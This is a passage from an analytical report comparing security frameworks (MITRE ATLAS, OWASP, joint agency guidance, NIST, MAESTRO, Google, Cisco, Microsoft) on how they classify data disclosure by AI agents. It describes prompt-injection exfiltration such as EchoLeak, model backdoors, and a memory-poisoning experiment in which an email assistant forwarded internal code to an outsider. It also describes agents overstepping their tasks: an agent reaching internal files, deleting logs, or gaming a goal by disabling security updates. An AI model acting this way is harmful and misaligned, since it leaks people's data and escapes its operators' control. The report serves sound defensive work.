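MITRE modeled ATLAS on ATT&CK, its older catalog of attacks on ordinary computer systems. In both, a tactic is what an attacker is trying to achieve at a given point, and a technique is a way of achieving it. A full record of an attack is a series of techniques, each serving a tactic.

In ATLAS, the theft of the supplier contract would take at least three entries. The stranger gets instructions into the assistant through LLM Prompt Injection. The assistant's next step, finding the contract, corresponds to the technique Data from AI Services, under the tactic of collection. Emailing the contract to the stranger is Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation, under the tactic of exfiltration. An analyst does not have to choose between classifying the incident as a hijacking or a theft, because each has its own entry.

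Many of the entries for agents are recent. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) lists 15 new techniques and sub-techniques in version 5.0.0, most of them specific to agents. MITRE developed them with the security company Zenity, which maintains its own open-source matrix of attacks on agents. Some of the new techniques are preparation, such as finding out which tools an agent has or what triggers it to act. Others include poisoning an agent's memory, changing its configuration, and searching its document store for passwords. Several cover steps an attacker takes before data leaves the system, which gives a defender a chance to notice the attack in progress.

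ATLAS has grown quickly since then. Version 5.1.0, from November 2025, had 16 tactics, 84 techniques and 56 sub-techniques, according to Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained*, and version 5.4.0 followed in February 2026. MITRE updated the catalog again in April. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports that a project with 16 companies, which ended with that update, produced more than 45 new techniques and sub-techniques. MITRE now issues releases monthly, so version numbers and counts go out of date quickly.

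Sequences can also show where a defense would help most. *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques* (Sundar, 2026) describes how MITRE staff drew flow diagrams of incidents involving OpenClaw, an open-source agent that completes tasks without continuous human oversight. They looked for "chokepoint" techniques, which attackers depend on. Blocking a chokepoint can stop attacks that begin differently and have different goals.

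Since version 5.0.0, ATLAS has graded the evidence for each technique, but it does not rank techniques by danger. A technique is "feasible" if it has worked in a research setting, "demonstrated" if it has worked in an exercise on a realistic system, and "realized" if an attacker has used it in a real incident. By these definitions, EchoLeak, which has no known victims, is demonstrated. The fake Postmark connector would be realized, since the OWASP draft reports that it was found in the wild. The grades are a poor guide to harm, because a realized technique might expose a meeting schedule while a feasible one might expose a hospital's records.

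ATT&CK itself now also includes attacks through agents. Its October 2026 version added prompt injection and the removal of information through AI agents, according to a Japanese news report by 三村 (2026), *MITRE ATT&CK v20公開、AI悪用・MFA回避の攻撃手法を追加*. MITRE's *Updates* (2026) reports 227 techniques in that version's section on company networks. Security teams that already use ATT&CK may therefore come across data theft by agents there, even if they never use a specialist AI catalog.

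### Where data disclosure goes

Both systems cover disclosures that an attacker causes, though OWASP's list classifies them by how the attacker got in. Accidental disclosures fit much less well. In the table below, the first four OWASP entries follow examples from OWASP or Giskard, and the other placements are inferred from the published definitions.

| Disclosure | OWASP agentic list | MITRE ATLAS |
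|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Agent Goal Hijack | Prompt injection, collection, exfiltration |
| Secret spelled out in ping lookups | Tool Misuse and Exploitation | Exfiltration |
| Stray token used to make private code public | Identity and Privilege Abuse | AI Agent Tool Invocation |
| Fake Postmark connector | Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities | Supply-chain compromise, exfiltration |
| Contract sent to the wrong Maria | Possibly Tool Misuse and Exploitation | None, as there is no attacker |
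| Shared memory reveals a planned dismissal | No clear category | None, as there is no attacker |
| Medicare portal breach | Possibly Rogue Agents | Only if the agent counts as the attacker |

The wrong-Maria case might count as tool misuse (ASI02) because Microsoft's *Addressing the OWASP Top 10 Risks in Agentic AI* lists ambiguous instructions among its causes. Shared memory is harder to place, because ASI06 is about poisoned memory, and an assistant that repeats a manager's question to a colleague is using an accurate memory. The Medicare agent doesn't fit well under Rogue Agents, because it kept pursuing the task OpenAI had set it and went wrong in how it did that task.

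### For and against leaving disclosure off the list

The argument for OWASP's design is that engineers fix causes, and a "data disclosure" heading would name an outcome every firm wants to avoid without indicating what to change. The defenses Sotiropoulos recommends depend on the type of failure. They include filtering the agent's inputs and requiring approval for individual actions to counter hijacking, limiting each token to one workflow to counter stray credentials, and using signed software with fixed version numbers to counter bad components. A firm that responded to EchoLeak by checking the signatures on its connectors would still be exposed, because EchoLeak did not involve a fake connector.

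A separate heading for data disclosure would also overlap with much of the list. Sotiropoulos's descriptions mention exfiltration under goal hijack, tool misuse and supply chain, and the stray GitHub token leads to disclosure as well. Fixing the cause prevents other kinds of harm too. If a firm stops strangers from hijacking its mail assistant, it protects the contract from deletion as well as theft.

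This argument would be more convincing if the list contained only causes, but one entry, Cascading Failures, describes how damage spreads, whatever started it. Microsoft calls the ten entries "failure modes", which suits this mixture better than "causes". Since the contributors included a pattern of spreading damage, they could also have included data disclosure.

A list organized by attack and failure type is least helpful to people whose job is defined by the outcome. A data-protection officer, who oversees a firm's compliance with privacy law, needs to know which agents could reveal personal data, to whom, and whether a regulator must be told. No heading on OWASP's list matches those questions, so the officer would have to read all ten entries and pick out the parts about data. Even then, the officer would find little about an assistant that reveals one employee's affairs to another through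 shared memory, because the list may not cover accidental disclosure.

Even supporters of the list tend to think of disclosure as a risk in its own right. In comments that OWASP published with the press release, Udo Sglavo of the software company SAS names "tool misuse, prompt injection, and data leakage" as new failure modes of agents, but only tool misuse is a heading in the list. In SC Media, Dor Sarig, who runs the security firm Pillar Security, argues that companies once kept their most valuable data behind several layers of defense and now feed it directly to agents. Sarig sells protection against this, but his observation matches how companies connect agents to mailboxes and document stores.

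Sotiropoulos's presentation rates the risk complexity of built-in assistants such as Copilot as low because it describes the risk as "limited to manipulation and data leaks". This does not strictly conflict with the severity score of 9.3 out of 10 that Microsoft gave EchoLeak, since complexity is not the same as severity. But a manager reading the slide could easily conclude that data leaks are among the milder harms agents can cause.

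OWASP can reply that nobody should use the agentic list alone. Its list for language-model applications has an entry for sensitive information disclosure, and the press release describes that list as a core resource that OWASP will keep updating. In November 2026 OWASP also published further parts of a separate guide to data security for generative AI. An officer with all of these documents would be reasonably well served, but one whose firm has adopted only the agentic list would have no disclosure category to work from. OWASP's severity-scoring project for agents, whose ten categories differ somewhat from the list's, has no such category either.

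Cisco, which has published its own framework, argues more broadly that top-ten lists cover too narrow a range of risks and divide it too coarsely. The supply-chain entry is an example of the coarse grouping. Its working draft covers poisoned prompt templates, tools with misleading descriptions, services with look-alike names, and software packages that search developers' machines for passwords. A firm could defend itself well against one of these and remain vulnerable to the rest, yet an auditor's checklist might have a single box for all four.

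Fidelis Security describes the top ten as a fast-access version of the deeper catalog, with mitigation steps that a team can act on within a quarter. This amounts to a reply to the criticism, since a team that needs finer divisions can look them up, and a short list is more likely to be read. Views within Cisco also differ. Hyrum Anderson, a senior director there who sat on OWASP's review board, called the list "a thoroughly validated foundation". His praise is compatible with the criticism, since experts can check ten entries thoroughly and still leave things out.

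The reply is a better answer to the complaint that the classification is too coarse than to the complaint that it is too narrow. Dividing the supply-chain entry into more specific threats helps a team that already knows it has a supply-chain problem, but not a firm whose assistant has told an employee about a colleague's dismissal, because no attacker was involved and every component worked as its developers intended.

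## Classifying risks by their source in the system

Risks can also be classified by the part of the system where the trouble started. This makes it easier to place a case such as an assistant telling one employee about a colleague's planned dismissal, which is hard to place on a list of attacks and failures. Six government cyber security agencies used this approach in *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) published on May 1. NIST used a much shorter version in its request for information. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, has a more detailed one called MAESTRO, which divides an agent system into seven layers.

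None of the three has a main category for data disclosure, although the six agencies mention it under every one of their categories.

### The six agencies' five categories

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, including the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and National Security Agency (NSA), wrote the guidance for governments, companies and operators of critical infrastructure. It covers both attacks on an agent and harm from the agent's own behavior, so an accident can count as a security risk.

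The agencies want organizations to manage agents within their existing security programs, on the grounds that an agent is still an IT system and faces many of the same threats. Several of the agencies' risk categories would be familiar to an administrator who has never used an agent.

Privilege risks come from the access rights an agent holds. In the agencies' scenario, an organization uses an agent to handle procurement approvals and gives it broad access to financial systems, email and contracts. The organization reviews those permissions only when it first installs the agent. Other agents come to trust the procurement agent's output. An attacker then compromises a low-risk tool in the agent's workflow, inherits the agent's rights, and uses them to change contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because these actions appear to be a trusted agent's usual work.

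The agencies use "privilege compromise" more broadly than OWASP does. They apply it whenever an agent gains more rights than its function requires, even through a configuration mistake, whereas OWASP's definition involves an attacker. The agencies would therefore classify a calendar bot that can see everyone's meetings as a privilege compromise, while OWASP would consider it only a weakness.

Design and configuration risks come from how an organization puts the system together. In one scenario, an organization uses an agent to sort customer support tickets and look up account information. It adds a scheduling component from another company without properly reviewing the component's privileges. When an attacker compromises the component, the agent keeps relying on permission checks it made at startup, so it can use account functions that should require a new check each time. Weak separation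 between agents then lets the attacker reach the agents that handle billing and refunds.

Behavior risks concern what an agent does with the access it has. In one scenario, a malicious insider asks an update agent to install a security patch and also clean up the firewall logs. The agent installs the patch and deletes the logs, because it has permission to delete them and nothing checks whether the insider has that permission too.

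Behavior risks also include failures that involve no malicious person. An agent told to keep a server running as much as possible might disable security updates because they require a restart. Researchers call this specification gaming, in which a system meets the wording of a goal while defeating its purpose. The agencies put prompt injection, in which an outsider tricks the agent, in the same category, under malicious exploitation.

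Structural risks arise from the connections among agents, tools and the outside world. The agencies describe planning, retrieval and execution agents with a small flaw in how they hand over work. The agents keep replanning and passing unclear subtasks to one another until the system runs short of resources. Some produce false results, which others accept. One agent picks a malicious or badly configured tool, which sends harmful instructions back into the system, compromises another agent and gets access to sensitive documents. Fixing any one bug would not have been enough, because the failure came from how the parts depended on each other.

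Accountability risks make an incident hard to trace. If several agents jointly approve a payment that turns out to be wrong, incomplete logs may not show which agent or design choice was responsible. This category is an odd fit for a list of sources because poor records don't start an incident, though they do make one last longer. OpenAI took about two months to notice the Medicare breach, and Services Australia could not investigate before it knew about the intrusion.

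A compromised or malicious outside tool appears in the privilege, design and structural scenarios. OWASP's supply-chain category could plausibly cover all three. The agencies separate them by what made the tool so damaging: excessive rights in the procurement case, outdated permission checks in the support case, and misplaced trust among agents in the structural case. This classification is useful to a firm that expects some of its tools to fail and wants to limit the damage. It is less useful for counting incidents, because the support agent also had overly broad access, so its case could equally be classed as a privilege risk.

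### Where the guidance mentions data disclosure

The guidance has an entry called "Data" under structural risks, but it is only three sentences long. It warns that the prompts, documents and keys in an agent system attract attackers, but it does not describe how any of this material would get out. For that, a reader has to look elsewhere:

| Category | Where disclosure comes up | Is an attacker involved? |
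|---|---|---|
| Privilege | An agent with excessive rights reads data it should not see | Not necessarily |
| Design and configuration | A compromised component gives access to customer accounts | Yes |
| Behavior | An attacker uses a hijacked agent as an insider to steal data | Yes |
| Structural | A compromised agent sends data out, or an eavesdropper reads agents' messages | Yes |
| Accountability | An agent secretly sends data out through a tool, or a faulty tool leaks it | Not necessarily |

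Disclosure is part of the harm in two of the agencies' five scenarios, the support agent and the failing group of agents. The other three end in altered contracts, deleted logs and an unexplained error. None of the five involves disclosure alone, even though EchoLeak had been public for almost a year when the guidance came out.

Still, accidental disclosure fits these categories better than it fits OWASP's agentic list. The contract sent to the wrong Maria belongs under behavior, where the agencies name misinterpretation of human intent as a common risk. The Medicare breach also belongs there, since the agent pursued an assigned goal by means nobody had approved. The shared memory that revealed a planned dismissal is best described as a design risk, because the disclosure resulted from the organization's choice to give one memory to people with different access rights. The guidance has no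 example quite like it.

An engineer can use these placements to see where to look for a fix, but a data-protection officer would have the same difficulty as with OWASP's list, because disclosures are spread over all five categories.

### What the low-risk rule implies

The agencies do not rank their categories, although they discuss privilege first, call it "a key concern", and write that an agent's privileges directly determine the level of risk it can introduce. Privilege limits how much an agent can disclose, so stricter access rights protect against disclosure as well as fraud and deletion.

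Their introduction gives a better indication of how much disclosure matters to them. They advise organizations never to give agents broad or unrestricted access, "especially to sensitive data or critical systems", and to use them only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". If "non-sensitive" refers to data, a firm that strictly followed this advice would prevent most data disclosure by agents. An agent that works only with public brochures has nothing sensitive to reveal, but it could still delete the brochures or send thousands of unwanted emails. On this reading, the rule protects against disclosure more completely than against several other harms, although the entry on disclosure is only three sentences long.

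Some of the detailed advice supports this reading. The agencies recommend human approval where an error would have serious consequences, and their examples are system resets, deletion of critical records and "network egress", meaning data leaving the organization's network. This puts outgoing data in the same group as deleted records. The agencies also recommend data loss prevention software, which looks for sensitive material on its way out, and want organizations to adapt it to how agents behave.

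The agencies also advise organizations to classify an agent's actions by potential impact, likelihood and reversibility. A firm could use these criteria to rank its own risks, and reversibility would often move disclosure up the list. If the mail assistant deletes a supplier contract, the firm can restore it from a backup, but if the assistant emails the contract to a competitor, the firm has no reliable way to get the information back. Mistaken payments and damage to industrial equipment can also be irreversible, however, so reversibility alone doesn't put disclosure first.

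The agencies never define a sensitive task, so the rule supports only limited conclusions. A task can also be more or less sensitive than the data it uses. Opening a floodgate is a sensitive operation even if the controls contain nothing confidential. Summarizing email is routine, but the inbox may contain medical details and unsigned contracts. Read strictly, the rule would forbid almost any assistant with access to an inbox. The agencies probably don't intend that, because they criticize an email assistant for being able to write to any inbox but don't object to email assistants in general.

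The rule also looks more like a starting point than a permanent limit. The conclusion of the guidance recommends "beginning with clearly defined low risk tasks", and other passages describe how to increase an agent's access and independence in stages. In July 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) again advised organizations to start with lower-risk uses before expanding. Its article lists "data compromise" alongside privilege escalation, prompt injection, deceptive behavior and cascading failures. The list gives data compromise the same prominence as the other risks, but it is a passing summary and its order may mean nothing.

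The agencies say they are cautious because agent security in general is immature. They expect agents to behave unexpectedly until methods and standards improve, and they don't single out leaks. The rule shows at most that sensitive data is one of the main reasons to keep an agent away from a task, along with the danger of the actions involved. It doesn't show that the agencies would rank a leaked contract as a greater risk than a fraudulent payment.

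An agent can also disclose data when its assigned task is harmless. The Medicare agent's task was to find a published health statistic, which would probably have counted as low-risk and non-sensitive. The agent reached internal files by going beyond that task, which is why the agencies also recommend controls that stop an agent from moving into riskier activities on its own.

### NIST's three sources of risk

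In January 2026, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation issued a request for information on securing AI agents. The request focuses on risks that come from putting a machine learning model inside a system, and sets aside those that agents share with ordinary software, such as flaws in how a system checks a user's identity. NIST divides the model-related risks by whether they come from an attack through data, a model with a planted backdoor, or an uncompromised model.

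A backdoor is hidden behavior that a particular trigger activates. For example, a dishonest supplier could train a model to work normally until it reads a certain phrase in an email, then forward the user's latest documents. A filter for suspicious instructions might not flag the phrase, because the harmful behavior is already in the model.

Data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the material used to train a model, is classified differently in two January documents. The formal notice of January 8 groups it with indirect prompt injection as an attack through data. NIST's plainer announcement of January 12, *CAISI Issues Request for Information About Securing AI Agent Systems*, lists it as an example of an insecure model. Both classifications make sense. A developer investigating how its training data became corrupted would look for an attack, while a firm that bought the finished model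 would just want to know whether it is safe. But two analysts who used the two versions to count incidents would get different totals for each category.

The uncompromised-model category matters most for accidents. The table below places some disclosures in the agencies' scheme and in NIST's, judging by the published definitions:

| Disclosure | Six agencies | NIST's request |
|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Behavior | Hostile data |
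| Backdoored model forwards documents | Behavior or structural | Compromised model |
| Contract sent to the wrong Maria | Behavior | Uncompromised model |
| Shared memory reveals a planned dismissal | Design and configuration | Possibly uncompromised model |
| Thief queries a database with an agent's stolen key | Privilege | Outside its scope |
| Medicare portal breach | Behavior | Uncompromised model |

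NIST's categories help assign responsibility. A firm worried about hostile data can restrict what its agent reads, and one worried about backdoors can examine its supplier. If an uncompromised model might cause the harm, neither precaution is enough, and the firm has to limit or monitor the agent's actions regardless of the input.

However, the request excludes stolen keys because they threaten all kinds of software. That is reasonable for a research program on what is new about agents, but a firm that used the three sources as a complete checklist would miss an ordinary way to lose data. That loss is more likely when an agent holds many keys.

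### What respondents told NIST

The comment period closed on March 9, 2026. *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (NIST AI 800-5; Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026) reports wide agreement among respondents that agents bring new security threats and that security concerns are holding back adoption. Respondents also widely agreed that established cybersecurity principles still apply but need adapting. They suggested that the government offer guidance on implementation, help organizations share information, and promote standards.

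These findings fit the six agencies' view that agent security belongs within existing security programs. They are weak evidence of how serious data disclosure is compared with other risks, because a threat that respondents agree is new is not necessarily worse than an old one, and respondents who sell or build agents may have their own reasons for emphasizing obstacles to adoption.

The wording of the request may also have led respondents to say less about disclosure. Its first question, one of nine that NIST asked respondents to prioritize if they had limited time, was about threats to agents that are "distinct from those affecting traditional software systems". Data disclosure is among the oldest problems in computer security, and a badly protected database can leak too, so a respondent could consider disclosure the worst thing an agent might do and still leave it out of the answer. Prompt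 injection fits the question much better. None of the numbered questions is specifically about leaks, although one mentions managing sensitive data as a possible control.

Some replies focused on what agents do and how attackers reach them. According to Cybersecurity Dive, the software industry group BSA described four threats unique to agents, including autonomous behavior that leads to real-world actions. In *FMF Response to CAISI RFI on Agentic Security* (2026), the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, recommended more work on tool access and resistance to prompt injection.

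Princeton University's *RFC AI Agent Security* argues for more attention to accidents and treats unreliable behavior as a security vulnerability even when there is no adversary. This is sensible because, in the wrong-Maria case, the recipient can misuse the contract even though no attacker was involved. Under NIST's wording, an error counts only if it threatens confidentiality, integrity or availability. This limit addresses the objection that calling every error a vulnerability would make security teams responsible for ordinary software quality. For example, an assistant's error could count if it sends a summary to the wrong person, but not if it only writes the summary clumsily.

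*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), from the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA, defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that neither its operator nor an adversary directed, and thereby compromises the operator's controls.

NIST is also revising its taxonomy of attacks. The draft, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin et al., 2026), arranges attacks by learning method, stage in a system's life, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. NIST (2026) says the draft focuses on agents and includes a new index of attacks on them. Comments are open until December 18, 2026. Because the taxonomy covers attacks, it is of little use for classifying accidental disclosures, which the request for information does cover.

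### MAESTRO's seven layers

MAESTRO, which the Cloud Security Alliance published in February 2025, is a method for threat modeling. Where the six agencies use broad categories such as behavior, MAESTRO follows the system's architecture. Its layers are:

1. **Foundation models:** the language model itself.
2. **Data operations:** the documents and databases an agent uses, and the software that retrieves them.
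3. **Agent frameworks:** the software that connects the model to tools and manages its steps.
4. **Deployment and infrastructure:** the servers and networks the agent runs on.
5. **Evaluation and observability:** tests, logs and monitoring.
6. **Security and compliance:** protections and rules that apply across all the other layers.
7. **Agent ecosystem:** the users, applications and other agents that the agent deals with.

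A team using MAESTRO first divides its system into these layers and lists the threats to each. It then looks for threats that cross layers, estimates their likelihood and impact, and plans its defenses. Any ranking comes from the team's own estimates, so the layer numbers don't indicate priority.

For the mail assistant, the team might find that the document search, part of data operations, returns files the employee is not allowed to see. It might also find that the logs, part of observability, keep copies of those files. Both problems lead to data disclosure, but they need different repairs, often by different people. Changing the search permissions would not remove the copies already in the logs.

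MAESTRO lists data exfiltration under data operations, leaks through monitoring under observability, and data leakage under threats that cross layers. The cross-layer entry is necessary because many disclosures involve more than one layer. EchoLeak depended on the model, the retrieval software and a permitted web service, so assigning it to one layer would leave out most of what went wrong.

The six agencies also object to analyzing components one at a time, arguing that risks in agent systems often emerge from interactions. They recommend System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology for studying safety in complex systems. It begins with the losses an organization wants to prevent, then works back to the controls and interactions that could allow them. A hospital could start with the disclosure of a patient's record and trace it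 through the agent's access rights, its memory, its tools and the staff who approve its messages. After identifying data disclosure as the problem, the hospital would still need the agencies' categories or MAESTRO's layers to decide where to intervene.

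## Classifying risks by outcome

Several published frameworks treat data disclosure as a risk category, as a hospital does when it starts its analysis from the loss of a patient's record. The frameworks differ on which disclosures belong in that category.

### Four concerns and their origin

In its March 2026 reply to NIST's request for information, the Frontier Model Forum names four "primary security concerns" about agents: rogue action, sensitive data disclosure, integrity attacks and unsafe configuration.

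Rogue action is unintended, harmful or policy-violating behavior by an agent. Sensitive data disclosure is the unauthorized exposure of private or sensitive information. The Forum considers disclosure harder to contain in agents than in traditional software because agents have broad access. Integrity attacks corrupt the model itself, mainly during training, for instance by planting a backdoor. Unsafe configuration covers mistakes by the deploying organization, such as weak authentication or using the agent beyond its intended design. The Forum warns that these mistakes can turn a localized prompt manipulation into a broader breach.

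The Forum numbers the four concerns but doesn't say that the order is a ranking. It calls them all "primary", which implies only that they matter more than any concerns it left out. Disclosure is second on the list, but that isn't evidence that AI developers consider it their second-greatest worry. None of the five areas in which the Forum recommends more research and guidance is specifically about disclosure, though better control of tool access would prevent some leaks.

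The categories of rogue action and sensitive data disclosure come from a scheme that Google published in May 2025. The Forum's letter links to *Google's Approach for Secure AI Agents* (Díaz, Kern and Olive, 2025), and the two documents define rogue actions in almost identical words. Google's *Agent Risk Self Assessment*, a questionnaire for organizations with agents, uses the same two categories.

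Díaz and colleagues trace both risks to the way agents work. A model may respond differently to the same input, so developers cannot fully predict what it will do. Greater autonomy increases the damage an error or attack can cause. Agents also have trouble following a user's intent when the request is ambiguous or the input is untrustworthy, and organizations find it hard to manage agents' identities and privileges. The harm from a rogue action grows with the agent's powers. Disclosure can lead to privacy breaches, lost intellectual property and account takeover, and the harm is often irreversible.

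These are good reasons to worry about both risks, but they don't show that agents have only two major risks or that one is worse than the other. Díaz and colleagues call rogue actions "a primary security risk" and disclosure a "critical risk", but don't compare the two.

The boundary between rogue actions and data disclosure is also blurry. Under rogue actions, Díaz and colleagues describe two incidents that end in data disclosure. In one, an agent reads a malicious email and leaks the user's data. In the other, an agent asked to "email Mike about the project update" picks the wrong contact and shares sensitive information, the same mistake as in the wrong-Maria example. Under disclosure, they describe attackers who get an agent to put secrets into a web address or the note attached to a code change. An analyst who followed these examples could put a deliberate data theft under either heading.

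Google's questionnaire gives "Data Exfiltration" as another name for sensitive data disclosure, although exfiltration normally requires an attacker. An analyst might therefore leave accidental leaks out of the disclosure category, even when it is one of only two categories.

### Disclosure as an attacker's goal

Cisco's framework has a category for disclosure, but it mostly covers cases where someone is trying to get the data. *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (Chang, Saade and colleagues, 2025) sorts threats by 19 attacker objectives, divided into 40 techniques and 112 subtechniques. One objective, Data Privacy Violations, covers taking data through an agent's tools, extracting its hidden prompt, exposing details of the system, and working out whether a particular record was in a model's training data. This objective is broader than its name suggests, since it would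 include the theft of a supplier contract even if that violated nobody's privacy.

Chang and colleagues put other disclosures under other objectives, with stolen credentials under Privilege Compromise, the reconstruction of sensitive data from a model under Model Theft, and the logging of sensitive conversations under Surveillance. They also list confidential data and personal records as types of harmful content, a category for outputs that may cause harm without any attack. The wrong-Maria case probably fits best there, since their examples of material not meant for release include contracts. The same contract would then count as a privacy violation if a stranger stole it, but as harmful content if the assistant sent it to the wrong person. A firm would have to search at least five of the 19 objectives to count all its disclosures.

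The main text uses the code OB-002 for data theft, but the appendix uses it for jailbreaks, which are attempts to get around a model's safety rules.

*SingGuard-NSFA* (Li, Yi, Liao and colleagues, 2026) presents a taxonomy from Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company, that ties disclosure more directly to confidentiality. NSFA stands for "Not-Secure-For-Agents". The taxonomy was developed for a guardrail, which is software that screens an agent's input and output for threats. It has seven broad domains containing 185 specific variants, and matches each domain to confidentiality, integrity or availability.

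Two of the domains concern only confidentiality. Sensitive Information Stealing covers requests that try to extract confidential material, and Sensitive Information Leakage covers responses that expose credentials or secret keys. Prompt Injection & Jailbreak is the only domain that describes a technique, and it spans all three properties because an attacker can use an injected instruction to steal data, hijack the agent or make it waste computing power. Some disclosure attempts fall under this domain instead of the two confidentiality domains. For example, a request to fill in a template with fields for the system prompt and an access key is classified here as a "format-induced leak".

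The leakage domain can catch some accidents, since a guardrail can block a password in a response regardless of why the agent included it. But the domain covers only credentials and keys, so it would miss both the contract and the planned dismissal. The guardrail also examines each request or response separately. Whether an email discloses data depends on whether the recipient is entitled to it, and this is often impossible to determine from the text alone.

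### Disclosure that helps the next attack

Microsoft's AI red team, which attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses, published the first version of the company's taxonomy of AI agent failures in April 2025. Microsoft's *New whitepaper outlines the taxonomy of failure modes in AI agents* (2025) defines security failures as those that cause a loss of confidentiality, availability or integrity. The latest additions to the taxonomy include one kind of disclosure, but it concerns information about the agent itself.

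*Taxonomy of Failure Mode in Agentic AI Systems* (Bryan, Severi and colleagues), the first version of the taxonomy, lists eight effects separately from the failure modes that can cause them. The effects include denial of service, incorrect decisions, harm to users and the loss of an organization's own knowledge when it relies too much on agents. Denial of service is a loss of availability, but surprisingly for a list of outcomes, no effect corresponds to a loss of confidentiality. Data exfiltration comes up only as a further harm that may follow when an attacker abuses an agent's ability to act.

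Leaks do appear in the scenarios that illustrate the failure modes. In the scenario for incorrect permissions, an agent that should give staff a list of tasks also gives them the raw personnel data behind it. In the one for loss of data provenance, documents lose their classification labels as agents pass them along, so a user sees material above their clearance. In another scenario, an agent asks a user for permission to send an email without naming the recipients or mentioning the sensitive document attached. Bryan and colleagues classify this as a safety failure rather than a security failure, because the user could not give meaningful consent.

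Their main experiment also ended in data disclosure, although they present it as memory poisoning. They built an email assistant on OpenAI's GPT-4o model and sent it a message that looked like a question about software documentation but also asked it to remember to forward future replies about the company's code to an outside address. The assistant stored this request as a fact. When ten emails about internal code arrived later, it forwarded sensitive messages in four cases. In the other six, it had not checked its memory. After the researchers instructed it to check its memory before responding, the attack succeeded more than 80 percent of the time.

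Bryan and colleagues recommend authenticating or validating anything the assistant stores, which fits their classification of the problem as memory poisoning. A team that classified it as data disclosure might instead have checked outgoing mail for unfamiliar recipients. Either control could have stopped this attack, but the mail check might also catch leaks that don't involve memory.

Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (June 2026) adds seven failure modes after a year of tests on deployed agents. They include goal hijacking, compromised supply chains, and instructions hidden in images an agent sees on a screen. The one that concerns disclosure, Capability / Architecture Disclosure, occurs when an agent reveals details such as its tool names, the structure of its hidden prompt, or the rules for when it must ask a human for approval.

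Microsoft argues that a leaked system prompt is mostly an embarrassment in a chatbot, but that an attacker can learn from an agent's prompt what to exploit. Many of the red team's most damaging attacks depended on such details, and the testers could often get them just by asking. A leaked system prompt is therefore more likely to count as sensitive in an agent than in a chatbot. A disclosure can also be the outcome of one incident and help cause another.

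The frameworks differ most in what they leave outside their disclosure categories:

| Framework | Category for disclosure | Disclosures that go elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | Sensitive Data Disclosure | Data access through unsafe configuration |
| Díaz and colleagues (Google) | Sensitive data disclosure | Email to the wrong contact |
| Chang and colleagues (Cisco) | Data Privacy Violations | Stolen credentials, logged conversations, confidential text in outputs |
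| Microsoft | Capability / Architecture Disclosure | Leaks of personal or company data |
| *SingGuard-NSFA* | Sensitive Information Stealing and Sensitive Information Leakage | Templates that prompt the agent to fill in secrets |

### What coverage counts measure

The NSFA researchers checked their taxonomy against three OWASP lists. By their count, it covers 8 of the 10 items on the 2025 list for language-model applications, 8 of the 17 threats in the longer agentic catalog, and 6 of the 10 items on the agentic top ten. The four agentic top-ten items it omits are supply-chain vulnerabilities, insecure communication between agents, cascading failures and rogue agents. The researchers say a guardrail cannot detect any of the risks the taxonomy omits in a single request or response.

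The counts help a firm considering the guardrail see what it covers, and that the firm needs other protection against a poisoned connector or a forged message between agents. The low figure of 8 out of 17 is only a mild criticism, because the guardrail wasn't designed to monitor a whole network of agents.

However, the counts don't measure how well the guardrail works. An item counts as covered if the taxonomy includes it, whether the software catches nearly every example or only a few. Separate tests measure detection, and the researchers acknowledge that their results may be inflated on the two test sets they built. The counts also don't show how much of each item the taxonomy covers. For example, memory poisoning counts as covered, but a tool that reads one message at a time could at best spot the text that plants a false memory, and could not follow the effects over the next month.

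The three results are also not independent confirmations, because OWASP wrote all three lists and the lists overlap. For example, an entry on tool misuse counts under both the catalog and the agentic top ten.

The counts can be misleading about data disclosure. The agentic top ten has no disclosure heading, so NSFA's two disclosure domains match no item on it. A taxonomy could cover all ten items and still have no category for disclosure. The list for language-model applications includes sensitive information disclosure, which NSFA covers, but only as one of ten equally weighted items.

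*Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026), a larger comparison, has a related problem. It scores 16 frameworks against 193 threats in nine categories. Data leakage has 34 of these threats and injection has 7, so a framework can gain almost five times as much from guidance on leakage. This difference reflects how finely the researchers divided leakage more than how dangerous it is. OWASP's Agentic Security Initiative comes first, with at least moderate guidance on 65.3 percent of the threats. If only direct and specific guidance counted, its score would fall to 14.5 percent.

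### Legal duties and losses

A disclosure category is useful mainly because many obligations depend on what happened to the data. European data protection law, for instance, defines a personal data breach to include accidental as well as unlawful disclosure. If an assistant sends a customer's medical details to the wrong person, the firm may have to notify a regulator even without an attack. A data-protection officer can start on that decision sooner if the report is filed under "disclosure" rather than "tool misuse".

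Chang and colleagues suggest that their categories can help companies classify incidents under NIS2, the European Union's directive on network security, which has its own reporting rules. But legal duties don't always depend on outcomes. Their most detailed legal example connects goal hijacking to the Budapest Convention, a cybercrime treaty that requires countries to criminalize illegal access and interference with data or systems. A prosecutor may therefore care more about how an attacker got in than about which files leaked. A company that deals with both regulators and the police needs to record the method of entry as well as the leaked files.

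Losses are also easier to match to outcomes than to causes. After a contract leaks, the firm has to estimate what a competitor could do with the terms, and the estimate is much the same whether a hostile email or a careless address lookup caused the leak. Insurance policies are written around losses and exclusions, while security catalogs mostly describe attacks. Leung and colleagues knew of no earlier work that systematically compared the main threat catalogs with what named insurance products cover, exclude or leave unmentioned. This suggests that matching threats to coverage takes work, though it doesn't prove that outcome categories would make it easy.

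Outcome categories also last longer. Microsoft added seven failure modes to its taxonomy in little over a year, partly because agents had started to operate graphical interfaces. It had to add an entry for leaks caused by text hidden on a screen, but these still fall under sensitive data disclosure in Google's taxonomy.

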